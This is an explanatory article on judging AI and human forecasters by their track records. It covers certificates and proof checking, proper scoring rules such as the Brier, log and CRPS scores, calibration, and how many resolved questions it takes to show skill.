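# Track records as evidence for AI forecasts and strategic advice

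## Why a forecast cannot be checked when it is made

A track record is the complete set of a forecaster's or adviser's past outputs, together with what happened afterwards. People have long used track records to decide how far to trust weather services, fund managers and intelligence analysts, and they now face the same decision about AI systems that put probabilities on future events and recommend courses of action. Some outputs can be trusted without a track record. A mathematical proof, for instance, can be written so that anyone can check it on the day it arrives, whoever or whatever produced it. A forecast cannot be checked when it is made, however capable the forecaster, because the event it concerns has not happened yet.

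### Outputs that come with their own evidence

A certificate is evidence, delivered with an output, that lets a simple and trusted checker confirm that the output is correct. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, give the example of deciding whether every point in a network can be coloured red or green so that no line joins two points of the same colour. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, and the user cannot tell whether a bug produced the answer. A certifying program also supplies a certificate. If the answer is yes, the certificate is the colouring itself, and the checker confirms that each line has a red end and a green end. If the answer is no, the certificate is a closed loop made of an odd number of lines. Colours would have to alternate around the loop, but with an odd number of lines the last point would have the same colour as the first,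 which it is joined to, so no valid colouring exists. The checker only has to confirm that the lines belong to the network, that they form a loop and that their number is odd.

The user does not need to know how the program found the loop, or even that every uncolourable network contains one. Nor does the program need to be reliable, because a wrong answer has no valid certificate, so it fails the check and the user rejects it.

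The same arrangement works between strangers. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed it for programs that run inside the core of an operating system, where a bad one can do great damage, and Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), worked it out in more detail. The owner of the receiving computer publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations a foreign program may perform and under what conditions. The program's author attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the policy. Before running anything, the receiving computer puts the proof through a short validator. The policy and that validator are the only things the owner has to trust. Most tampering with the program or the proof makes validation fail, and in the few cases where validation still succeeds, the altered program is safe too. (Safe, that is, under the policy. The proof does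 not show that the program is any good at its job.)

The largest demonstration so far came in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI models, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read in a reasonable time, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the intended theorem, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. One checker finished in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.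 None of these checks depended on the models' track record in mathematics.

Certificates can still fail in two ways. First, the formal statement may not match the claim people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is trivially false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. The same post reports that of 290 theorems OpenAI had published with Lean code, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main result. Second, the checker may have a bug. Paulson's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) recounts how a bug let a supposed refutation of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, past both Lean and a second checker in July 2026. Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, one of them with its own proof of consistency (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*,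 2026). People can find and repair both kinds of error today because the statements and checkers already exist.

### Why "70%" has no certificate

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner on the evening before the proof came out. Someone asked him how long it would take an AI to prove the hypothesis, and suggested several more years. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. Checkers needed about a day to go through the proof's 17 million lines, but nobody at the dinner could have checked whether "several more years" was right.

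A forecast that some event X has a 70% chance of happening cannot be checked when it is made, because the evidence needed to check it does not exist yet. Even the eventual outcome will show only whether X happened, not whether 70% was the right number. Either outcome is compatible with a forecast of 70%, 7% or 97%, and a single outcome can refute only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a paper on predicting heavy rain, treats an unlikely downpour that occurs anyway as a reason for weather services to doubt the forecasting system, but not as proof that the system is poor.

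A single event may have no definitive probability to compare a forecast with. The statistician Philip Dawid raises this doubt in *On Individual Risk* (2014), using Barack Obama's remark, after the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, that it had been "a 55/45 situation" whether bin Laden was in the building. Bin Laden was there, but that does not make 55% correct. One can look up how often an outcome occurred in similar cases, but the frequency depends on which cases count as similar. Matching on more details does not help much, because the group shrinks until only the case in question is left. Dawid proposes judging probabilities against outcomes over a long series, instead of against "true" probabilities.

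Some arithmetic shows how little one outcome reveals. Suppose Anna gave an event 90%, Ben gave it 60%, and it happened. Anna had assigned a probability of 0.9 to what occurred and Ben 0.6, so the outcome favours Anna by

0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 to 1.

Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. Someone who initially thought Anna and Ben were equally likely to have the right number should now favour Anna at odds of 3 to 2, which is a probability of 60%. That is weak evidence for choosing an adviser. If the event had not happened, the ratio would have been 0.1 to 0.4, or 4 to 1 in Ben's favour, because Anna's forecast was more confident.

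Over many events the ratios multiply, as long as the events are independent of each other. Each event that happens multiplies the evidence for Anna by 1.5, and each one that does not divides it by 4. If the two of them keep saying 90% and 60% about ten such events, the result depends on how many of the ten happen:

| Events that happened, out of 10 | What the ten outcomes favour |
|---|---|
| 10 | Anna, by 58 to 1 |
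| 9 | Anna, by 9.6 to 1 |
| 8 | Anna, by 1.6 to 1 |
| 7 | Ben, by 3.7 to 1 |
| 6 | Ben, by 22 to 1 |

The same method works when forecasters give different probabilities to different questions. For each question, it divides one forecaster's probability for what happened by the other's, then multiplies the results together. Weak evidence from individual questions adds up to strong evidence this way, but only if the questions are largely independent. Ten questions that all depend on one election behave more like a single question. The ratio also only compares the two forecasters. If two of the ten events had happened, it would have favoured Ben enormously, even though he would still have been a bad forecaster.

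Checking calibration requires many forecasts, for mathematical as well as practical reasons. Forecasters are calibrated if events to which they give 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on for other percentages. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, point out that nobody can assess this for an individual forecast, since there is only one observation to compare it with, but that a collection can be assessed as a whole. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, proved something stronger for forecasts of a quantity, in settings where no two cases are exactly alike. For any fixed forecasting rule, and any test that uses a finite amount of data and sometimes passes the rule, there is another way the world could be in which the rule is badly off in practically every individual case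 and the test passes it at least as often. Tests can establish that forecasts are right on average, but the average can hide consistent errors within groups. In an example from the same paper, the true value always falls below the forecast's midpoint for men and always above it for women, and the forecasts still look calibrated overall.

### What a reader can check straight away

A reader can check much of a forecast when it is made, including the arithmetic, the cited facts and whether the probabilities of all the possible outcomes sum to 1. These checks are worth making because a forecast that rests on an invented statistic deserves less trust, even if it turns out to be right.

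Passing them is another matter. Suppose one forecaster gives two election candidates 95% and 5%, and another gives them 5% and 95%. Both pairs sum to 1. Both forecasters may quote the same polls without a single error, and at least one of them is still far off. (Consistency does have a use as a test of forecasters over many questions, which is a separate topic.)

A forecaster could even prove part of a forecast formally. Given a statistical model of the election, a machine-checked proof might establish that the model implies a 70% chance of victory. The forecast could still be poor even though the proof is sound, because the proof does not show that voters behave as the model assumes. Similarly, a proof in Lean does not show that the Lean statement expresses the intended theorem. An expert can check that by reading the definitions, but nobody can check the model against next year's election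 until the election takes place.

Forecasters are hard to evaluate because their forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the gold standard for AI systems as asking about events that are still unresolved, waiting, and scoring the answers as the outcomes come in, which can take months or years. Researchers therefore often ask about past events and try to keep the outcomes from the system, but this shortcut has serious problems of its own.

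### Forecasts, advice and open-ended judgments

Forecasts that cannot be checked when they are made can still be evaluated later, in large numbers, but only if the answers become known. For much of what people want from experts or AI systems, the answers become known only in part or not at all.

Suppose a foundation can afford to support only one of two malaria vaccines, and an adviser predicts that regulators will license vaccine A by the end of 2030. This forecast resolves on a known date, when anyone can look up the answer and add the result to a tally of the adviser's forecasts.

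If the foundation follows the advice "Fund A rather than B", it will find out how A did, but not how B would have done with the same money. The result of the action not taken is called the counterfactual outcome, and whether the advice was good depends on comparing it with what happened. A's success does not show that the advice was right, because B might have succeeded sooner, and A's failure does not show that it was wrong, because B might have failed too. Collecting a hundred pieces of advice does not by itself solve this, since the counterfactual outcome is missing for every one of them.

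Some judgments may never be settled, such as "vaccines will do more against malaria this century than mosquito control will". Decades from now, both approaches will probably have contributed, each will have affected how much the other was used, and informed people may still disagree about which did more. Many opinions on research directions and long-term strategy are like this.

The boundary between forecasts and advice is not sharp. The advice to fund A presumably rests on some belief about A's chances of getting a licence. If the adviser writes that belief down with a number and a date, that part of the advice becomes a forecast, but the rest remains as hard to judge as before.

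### What a trustworthy record needs

A forecasting question's resolution is the ruling that settles its answer, and the moment when that happens. In the comments on Aaronson's post on the Riemann hypothesis, one person claimed victory in a bet that the hypothesis would be resolved by the end of 2027. Another suggested that a human mathematician might have proved it several months earlier. That makes no difference to the bet as described, but it could decide the answer to a question such as "Will an AI be the first to prove the Riemann hypothesis?" That answer could also depend on whether a proof is dated from the day it comes out or the day others confirm it.

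The bet also illustrates how little evidence an isolated success provides, because it is one outcome and readers of the comment do not know what other bets its author made. A collection of such claims becomes a record that an outsider can use when it meets four conditions.

Each forecast needs to be recorded and dated before the answer is known, in a form that nobody can alter afterwards. Forecasters often revise their numbers as news comes in, so the record has to keep every version with its own date. Someone who said 40% for a year and 98% on the last evening should not get credit for a year at 98%.

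A track record has to include every forecast, even the embarrassing ones, because anyone who makes enough predictions can pick out an impressive set.

A forecasting question must state beforehand what will count as a yes. *Question writing*, guidance from the large forecasting platform Metaculus, asks question writers to consider how their criteria would apply if something unexpected happened. This gets harder as the horizon gets longer. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* mentions a question that depends on a particular news outlet's reports. If the outlet closes, the question has no clear answer unless the writer included a fallback. But a commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argues that the more precisely writers define the rules, the more likely the rules are to diverge from the headline question, which can produce a clear answer to something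 nobody was asking.

Forecasters should not resolve the questions they forecast, and neither should anyone else with a stake in the answer. Metaculus lets only its administrators resolve questions, not the people who wrote them. Administrators can also declare a question ambiguous or annul it, and the competition rules give Metaculus sole discretion over the final ruling. This prevents forecasters from ruling in their own favor, but everyone then depends on the platform's judgment. The record should also include annulled questions and the reason for each, because leaving them out could hide a forecaster's worst misses.

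## How resolved forecasts are scored

Once a question resolves, a scoring rule assigns the forecast a number based on the outcome, and the average of those numbers over many questions summarises the forecaster's record. The choice of rule matters because forecasters who know how they will be scored can adjust their forecasts to suit the rule. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that the scoring systems of his day could lead weather forecasters to predict something other than what they thought would happen, and he wanted a score that gave them no reason to do so.

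### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. (Brier's original version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every number. The figures here use the modern scale.)

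Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. The score she should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on what she reports, and (q − p)² is zero only if she reports what she believes. If she believes 70% and says 90% to sound decisive, her expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one, as is the case with the Brier score.

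Some sensible-looking scoring rules reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do best to exaggerate.

The other common choice is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. A forecast of 70% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in their review, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, that this rule is also strictly proper. The difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them, such as the ratio between Anna and Ben.

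The two scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score is 4.6. After a forecast of 0%, the Brier score is 1 and the log score is infinite, and no number of later successes can bring the average back down. This happened to the Korean Space Weather Agency in a comparison of solar flare forecasts in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023). The agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but its log score was infinite and Trinity's was 0.587. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat such a mistake as "an unforgivable sin". Whether the penalty is too harsh depends on how people use the forecasts. It seems reasonable if a forecast of 0% would lead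 them to drop every precaution against a disaster.

### Why the percentage of correct forecasts is a poor score

Many people would score a forecaster by counting how often she was on the right side of 50%. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes 70% expects the same score whether she reports 51%, 70% or 99%. The rule is proper because no other report has a higher expected score than her honest one, but it is not strictly proper because some dishonest reports have the same expected score.

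This measure can also make a useless forecast look excellent. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published results in 1884 for 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", of which 96.6% were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have got 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. That method would have missed all 51 tornado cases, 28 of which Finley had forecast correctly.

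One way to choose between scores is to ask what decisions the forecasts will inform. Suppose satellite operators take precautions whenever the probability of a solar flare exceeds some threshold. If precautions are cheap and damage is expensive, the threshold should be low. For any threshold, one can add up the costs of false alarms and missed flares. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that every proper score is a weighted average of these costs across thresholds. The percentage of correct forecasts puts all the weight on a threshold of 50%. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and the log score puts far more weight on those near 0% and 100%.

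In the solar flare comparison, Trinity's forecasts were better for users with thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean forecasts were better for users with thresholds above 50%. Neither was better for every user, so no score could have determined which was better overall.

### Splitting the Brier score into parts

A single average does not explain why a forecaster did well or badly. In 1973 Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of the Finley affair, showed that the Brier score splits into three parts:

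Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

To calculate them, put all forecasts with the same stated probability into a group and find how often the events in each group happened. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas, which in words are:

- Calibration error is the average of (frequency in the group − stated probability)².
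- Discrimination is the average of (frequency in the group − overall frequency)².
- Uncertainty is overall frequency × (1 − overall frequency).

The averages weight each group by its number of forecasts, so a group of twenty counts twice as much as a group of ten. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is largest when half the events happen.

Suppose Clara and Dan forecast the same ten events, five of which happen. Clara says 50% every time. Dan says 80% for five events, four of which happen, and 20% for the other five, one of which happens.

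| Questions | Happened? | Clara | Her score on each | Dan | His score on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Yes | 50% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 5 | No | 50% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 6 | Yes | 50% | 0.25 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 7 to 10 | No | 50% | 0.25 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.25 | | 0.16 |

Both are perfectly calibrated, because Clara's 50% events happened half the time, and Dan's 80% and 20% events happened 80% and 20% of the time. Clara's forecasts do not distinguish between the questions, so her discrimination is 0 and her score is 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The frequencies in Dan's two groups are each 0.3 away from the overall frequency of 0.5, so his discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09 and his score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16.

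If Dan had said 100% and 0% instead of 80% and 20%, he would have separated the questions just as well and been on the right side of 50% just as often. His calibration error would have been 0.2² = 0.04, making his Brier score 0.20. That is still better than Clara's, but his log score would have been infinite.

The solar flare forecasts differed in similar ways. The Korean agency had a calibration error of 0.007 and a discrimination of 0.035, while Trinity had a calibration error of 0.034 and a discrimination of 0.052. Trinity's forecasts contained more information, but its stated probabilities were further off. Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor discrimination, because users can adjust the probabilities once they know the pattern. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration did better than both on each measure, with 0.006 for calibration error and 0.073 for discrimination.

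The split is less clear-cut when forecasters use many different numbers. If every forecast is unique, each group contains one event and has a frequency of 0 or 1, so any forecaster appears to have perfect discrimination. If all the forecasts go into one group, nobody appears to have any. Analysts usually choose something in between, such as ten ranges of equal width. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a warning that this freedom lets an analyst "fudge results", whether deliberately or not. They propose an automatic method that chooses the groups so that those with higher forecasts never have lower frequencies. The total Brier score does not depend on the grouping, so it is safer to compare.

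### Skill scores and different sets of questions

A Brier score of 0.16 is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. A skill score compares it with the score of a simple reference forecast on the same questions:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference score).

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who matches the reference has a skill of 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill. With Clara as the reference, Dan's skill is 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 36%. Brier's 1950 article included ten real rain forecasts. It rained three times, so a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21. The forecaster scored 0.095, which is a skill of 55% relative to that constant forecast.

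That reference is a little unfair, since nobody knew beforehand that it would rain exactly three times. It also weakens the incentive to be honest, because the outcomes now affect the reference score as well as the forecaster's own. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this generally makes skill scores improper. For the Brier score, though, the advantage of reporting probabilities that differ from one's actual beliefs becomes negligible as the number of independent questions grows.

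Comparing raw scores from different sets of questions is a more serious mistake. Someone who knows only that a type of event happens 5% of the time, and always says 5%, can expect a Brier score of 0.0475. This looks much better than Dan's 0.16, but the low score comes from how rare the events are. Even when everyone answers the same mixed set, the uncertain questions dominate the average. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the other questions averages about 0.125. Another, who knows nothing about the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the other questions, gets a better average of about 0.10.

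Skill scores help only if the reference is suitable for each question. Suppose a forecaster always says 10% in a desert town where it rains on 10% of days, and 90% in a rainforest town where it rains on 90%. Her Brier score is 0.09. It rains half the time across both towns, so the reference score is 0.25 and her skill appears to be 64%, but it is zero when measured against each town's own climate. Hamill and Juras, in *Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics*, describe such "fictitiously high skill" as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data is misleading about the groups within it. A benchmark that compares AI systems on different questions has to estimate how hard each question was, as ForecastBench does with its difficulty adjustment.

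### Scoring forecasts of quantities

Many useful forecasts concern a number, such as how many measles cases a state will have next month. A forecaster can give a whole range of possible values with probabilities attached. Such a forecast implies a probability for every threshold: at most 100 cases, at most 101, and so on. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the Brier scores at all these thresholds. For a forecast with cumulative probabilities F(z) and an outcome y, it is

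CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 at thresholds the outcome did not exceed and 0 at lower ones. The result is in the same units as the quantity. If the forecaster names a single number with certainty, the CRPS is simply the distance between that number and the outcome. Again, lower is better.

Suppose Emma gives a 50% chance of 100 cases and a 50% chance of 200, while Finn gives a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of 1,000. There turn out to be 100 cases. On the question "Will there be more than 150?", Emma said 50% and scores 0.25, while Finn said 40% and scores 0.16, so Finn does better (lower scores are better). On the CRPS, Emma's error is 0.5² for each of the 100 cases between 100 and 200, a total of 25. Finn's is 0.4² for each of the 900 cases between 100 and 1,000, a total of 144. Emma does much better on the CRPS because, unlike the score on the single question,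 it depends on how extreme Finn's high estimate was.

As with the Brier score, the choice of reference forecast affects the apparent skill. Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperatures with an average CRPS of 0.138 degrees. Always forecasting the historical spread of temperatures would have scored 0.22, which gives the forecasts a skill of 37%. Because summers were getting warmer, a simple forecast based on the previous summer did better, scoring 0.18, and the forecasts' skill relative to it was 23%.

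### The same models, better and worse

The difference between threshold questions and the CRPS turned out to matter for AI systems. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026), Merrill, Lee and Karger tested language models on a simulated world built from Freeciv, an open-source strategy game about building empires. Computer players played the game until the researchers froze it at some turn. Each model then read a report on the situation and forecast what would come next. Some questions were yes-or-no, such as whether the Romans would have more money at turn 180 than at turn 60. Matching questions asked the models to forecast the amount itself by giving five points on a probability distribution.

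On the yes-or-no questions, more capable models tended to do better. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between a general capability index and forecasting performance was +0.45. A rank correlation is +1 if two orderings agree completely and −1 if they are exact opposites. On the matched numeric questions, scored with the CRPS across 28 models, the correlation was +0.67 at the shortest horizon but −0.42 at the longest.

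The reversal also appeared when Merrill and colleagues scored the same forecasts in both ways, so the wording of the questions did not cause it. They took the numeric forecasts for the four quantities prone to collapse, such as money and territory, and calculated the probability each forecast implied of exceeding a middling value. The correlation with capability was +0.50 when they scored those probabilities with the Brier score and −0.51 when they scored the numeric forecasts with the CRPS.

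The problem was in the high estimates. When growth was accelerating, more capable models recognised the pattern and raised their high estimates, but the growth then often broke down. The correlation was −0.62 in simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public health intervention, and +0.61 in series that grew linearly before a similar drop. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

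This is not evidence that capable models are worse forecasters in general. The researchers chose their data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation because the trend had broken in each case. The measles data is stronger evidence because it covers every usable season in the United States from 1928 to 1962. The correlation still fell in that data, from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at twenty. Telling the models that the numbers described a communicable disease removed most of the effect at twenty weeks, but less at shorter horizons. Influenza, which grew less explosively, showed no reversal. The newest model tested was Claude Opus 4.6, so later models may behave differently.

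The raised estimates may still have suited some purposes, despite their effect on the CRPS. An outcome should fall below a forecaster's 90th-percentile estimate 90% of the time. For the four collapse-prone quantities in the game, this happened only 61% of the time on average, and more capable models came closer to 90%. Their high estimates were too low less often, but could be far too high. A hospital might therefore prefer the more capable models if it only needs to know whether it will run out of beds, but not if it is deciding how many to buy.

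### Training a model on different scores

Developers can use a scoring rule to train a model as well as to test it. In theory, the choice among strictly proper rules should not matter, because the ideal answer is the same under all of them. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues checked this by training the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B five times on the same 7,076 resolved news questions, changing only the scoring rule. They used the Brier score, the log score and three less common rules. Each time, the model wrote eight answers per question, and training made the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely. They then tested the trained models on 965 other questions.

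All five versions beat the original model's Brier score of 0.186, scoring between 0.165 and 0.173, but they differed in calibration. The original model had an average calibration error of 11 percentage points. Training on the log score reduced this to about 4 points and training on the Brier score to about 6, while training on a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50% reduced it only to just under 10. The version trained on that rule also wrote about seven times as much text as the version with the shortest answers.

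The same forecast scores best under all the rules, but the rules differ in how much worse they score other forecasts. Training stops long before a model makes the best possible forecasts, so it matters which mistakes the rule penalizes most.

Some of the differences may be luck, since the main experiment trained only one model per rule. When Turtel and colleagues trained three models on the log score and three on the Brier score, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score, the opposite of the first result. The two groups still differed in the kind of error they made. According to a statistical model of the forecasts, Brier training made them reflect more relevant information, and log training reduced their noise, or random variation. Averaging many forecasts cancels much of the noise, so a developer who plans to do that might prefer the Brier-trained model, while someone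 who will act on a single forecast might prefer the log-trained one.

### When the recorded answer is wrong

All of these scores depend on the recorded answer being correct. Paleka and colleagues report that an automated system for resolving questions through web search got 1 to 5% of them wrong, and that the prediction market Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions wrongly or controversially. If 3% of the recorded answers are wrong, a forecaster who knew every outcome and always said 0% or 100% would get a Brier score of 0.03 instead of 0, and an infinite log score.

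Errors also change what a forecaster should say. If resolvers record the wrong answer with probability e, an event with probability p gets a recorded "yes" with probability

e + (1 − 2e)p.

If 2% of questions are resolved incorrectly, a forecaster who believes an event has a 1% chance gets the best expected score by saying about 3%. The scoring rule is still strictly proper for forecasting how the question will be resolved, but not for forecasting whether the event will happen. Reporting her true belief of 1% worsens her expected score by only about 0.0004 per question under the Brier score. Under the log score it worsens it by about 0.013, and by more if she is more confident.

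Paleka and colleagues prove that wrong resolutions can distort forecasters' incentives even when extreme probabilities are uncommon. They assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that errors are equally likely in both directions. Under the log score, a forecaster who knows every true probability can then improve her expected score by keeping all her forecasts within certain limits. If 5% of resolutions are wrong, the best limits are about 9% and 91%. The gain is small, but it gives her an incentive to hide what she knows about very likely and very unlikely events.

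Real errors may also be biased in one direction. A resolver that answers "no" whenever it finds no news report would favour forecasters who tend to predict "no", and adding more questions would not remove this bias.

Leaving out ambiguous questions, as Turtel and colleagues did in building their dataset, avoids some wrong answers but can also reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and half the times it happens, the platform annuls the question because of a dispute over the wording. Out of 100 such questions, about 50 resolve "no", 25 resolve "yes" and 25 are annulled. Only a third of the scored questions resolve "yes", so a forecaster who believes 50% would get the best score by saying 33%. The same distortion can affect forecasts about the results of an action if they are scored only when someone takes that action.

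## How many resolved forecasts it takes to show skill

A forecaster with a better average score than a rival may be more skilled or just luckier. Luck matters less as more questions resolve, but it often takes hundreds or thousands of questions to show that a difference in scores reflects skill.

### Comparing two forecasters

Suppose an event has probability p. Grace reports p, and Hugo reports some other number, q. Let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Hugo's Brier score is then worse than Grace's by

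D = (q − X)² − (p − X)²
= q² − p² − 2X(q − p).

The average value of X is p, so the average value of D is (q − p)². The only random part of D is X, which has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so D has a standard deviation of 2|q − p|√(p(1 − p)).

If p is 50% and q is 60%, Grace scores 0.25 whatever happens. Hugo scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, so he finishes 0.09 ahead of her or 0.11 behind. On average he is 0.01 behind, but the standard deviation of the gap is 0.1, ten times as large.

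Averaging over n independent questions divides the standard deviation by √n. Researchers usually want a test that has only a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For that, the expected difference must be about 2.8 times the standard deviation of the average (1.96 for the 5% and 0.84 for the 80%). Solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × 4p(1 − p) / (q − p)²
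≈ 31.4 p(1 − p) / (q − p)².

It therefore takes about 784 questions to show that Hugo is worse than Grace. If he were only 5 points off, it would take 3,136, because halving the error quadruples the number. It takes fewer questions when the answers are more predictable. If p is 90% and Hugo says 80%, about 280 are enough.

In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) use the same reasoning to plan a contest between AI systems and Polymarket prices. They assume that a system's forecasts differ from the market's by 15 percentage points on questions that could go either way. Detecting an improvement of 0.02 in the Brier score then takes 348 questions, and detecting one of 0.01 takes 1,392. They test only whether the system is better than the market. Testing for a difference in either direction, as above, would raise these numbers by about a quarter. They expect even a good system to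 beat the market by only about 0.01 to 0.03 in Brier score.

A simulation with more varied questions gives similar results. The true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One forecaster reported them exactly, and the others added random noise. With 100 questions, a standard test detected even a fairly large difference between forecasters less than half the time. With 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and a forecaster with half as much noise, whose numbers were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, did so about 24% of the time.

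All real forecasters make errors, so the comparison is usually between two imperfect records. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 100-question contests between forecasters who were always off by a fixed amount, too high or too low at random. A forecaster who was off by 10 points won 78% of the time against one who was off by 15. By the method above, a test would need roughly 1,100 questions to establish the difference. Anyone who has to choose between the two after 100 questions should still choose the one with the better score, because that will usually be the better forecaster, even though the evidence is far from conclusive.

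### Why the winner of a tournament may not be the best forecaster

Picking the best of many forecasters is harder than comparing two. Aldous also simulated a tournament with 300 contestants, whose errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points. The tournament again had 100 questions, with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestants never won.

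This happens because the best contestants all forecast very close to the true probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. Contestants who are off by about 10 percentage points do worse on average, but their forecasts vary more, and a few will happen to err mostly toward what actually occurs. Suppose every event has a probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster's squared errors over 100 questions add up to exactly 25. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random can expect a total of 26, but has about a 15% chance of beating 25. With 300 contestants, Aldous would expect a winning score of around 23, which the perfect forecaster cannot reach.

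The result depends on some contestants being nearly perfect. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, the better forecasters soon became the most likely to win, although the very best still won less often than one might expect. He also admits that the model is unrealistic. Its contestants have no consistent tendency to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent. Real forecasters read much of the same evidence, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction on a given question. Their forecasts would then vary less than in the model, and presumably fewer of them would beat the best forecasters by luck.

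A tournament winner's score is weaker evidence of skill than the same score from a forecaster chosen beforehand, even if no contestant gambles on purpose. But the simulation does not show that the winners of real tournaments are mediocre.

### Questions that depend on the same event

All these numbers assume that the questions are independent. Suppose fifty questions ask whether the United States will adopt various policies. Each policy is certain to be adopted if the Republican candidate wins the next election, and certain not to be if the Democrat wins. Iris gives the Republican a 60% chance and Jack gives him 40%, so they answer 60% and 40% to every question. If the Republican wins, Iris gets the better score on all fifty. Treating the questions as independent would mean multiplying fifty likelihood ratios of 1.5, which would favour her by more than 600 million to 1. But all fifty outcomes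 depend on one election, so the evidence favours her by only 1.5 to 1.

Questions usually overlap less than this. If N questions come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, they contain about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. For a single group of fifty, a correlation of 0.1 leaves an effective sample of 8.5, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves 2. Adding more questions about the same election soon stops helping, because the effective sample from one group can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, even a million questions would be worth no more than ten.

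The correction can be large. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on industrial maintenance, has thousands of questions, but they come in groups of about 45, each based on a single rule. The correlation within groups was about 0.9, so the effective sample was about 130. This widened the margin of error for a model's accuracy from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5. Three leading models had scored within a point of each other, so the benchmark could not separate them.

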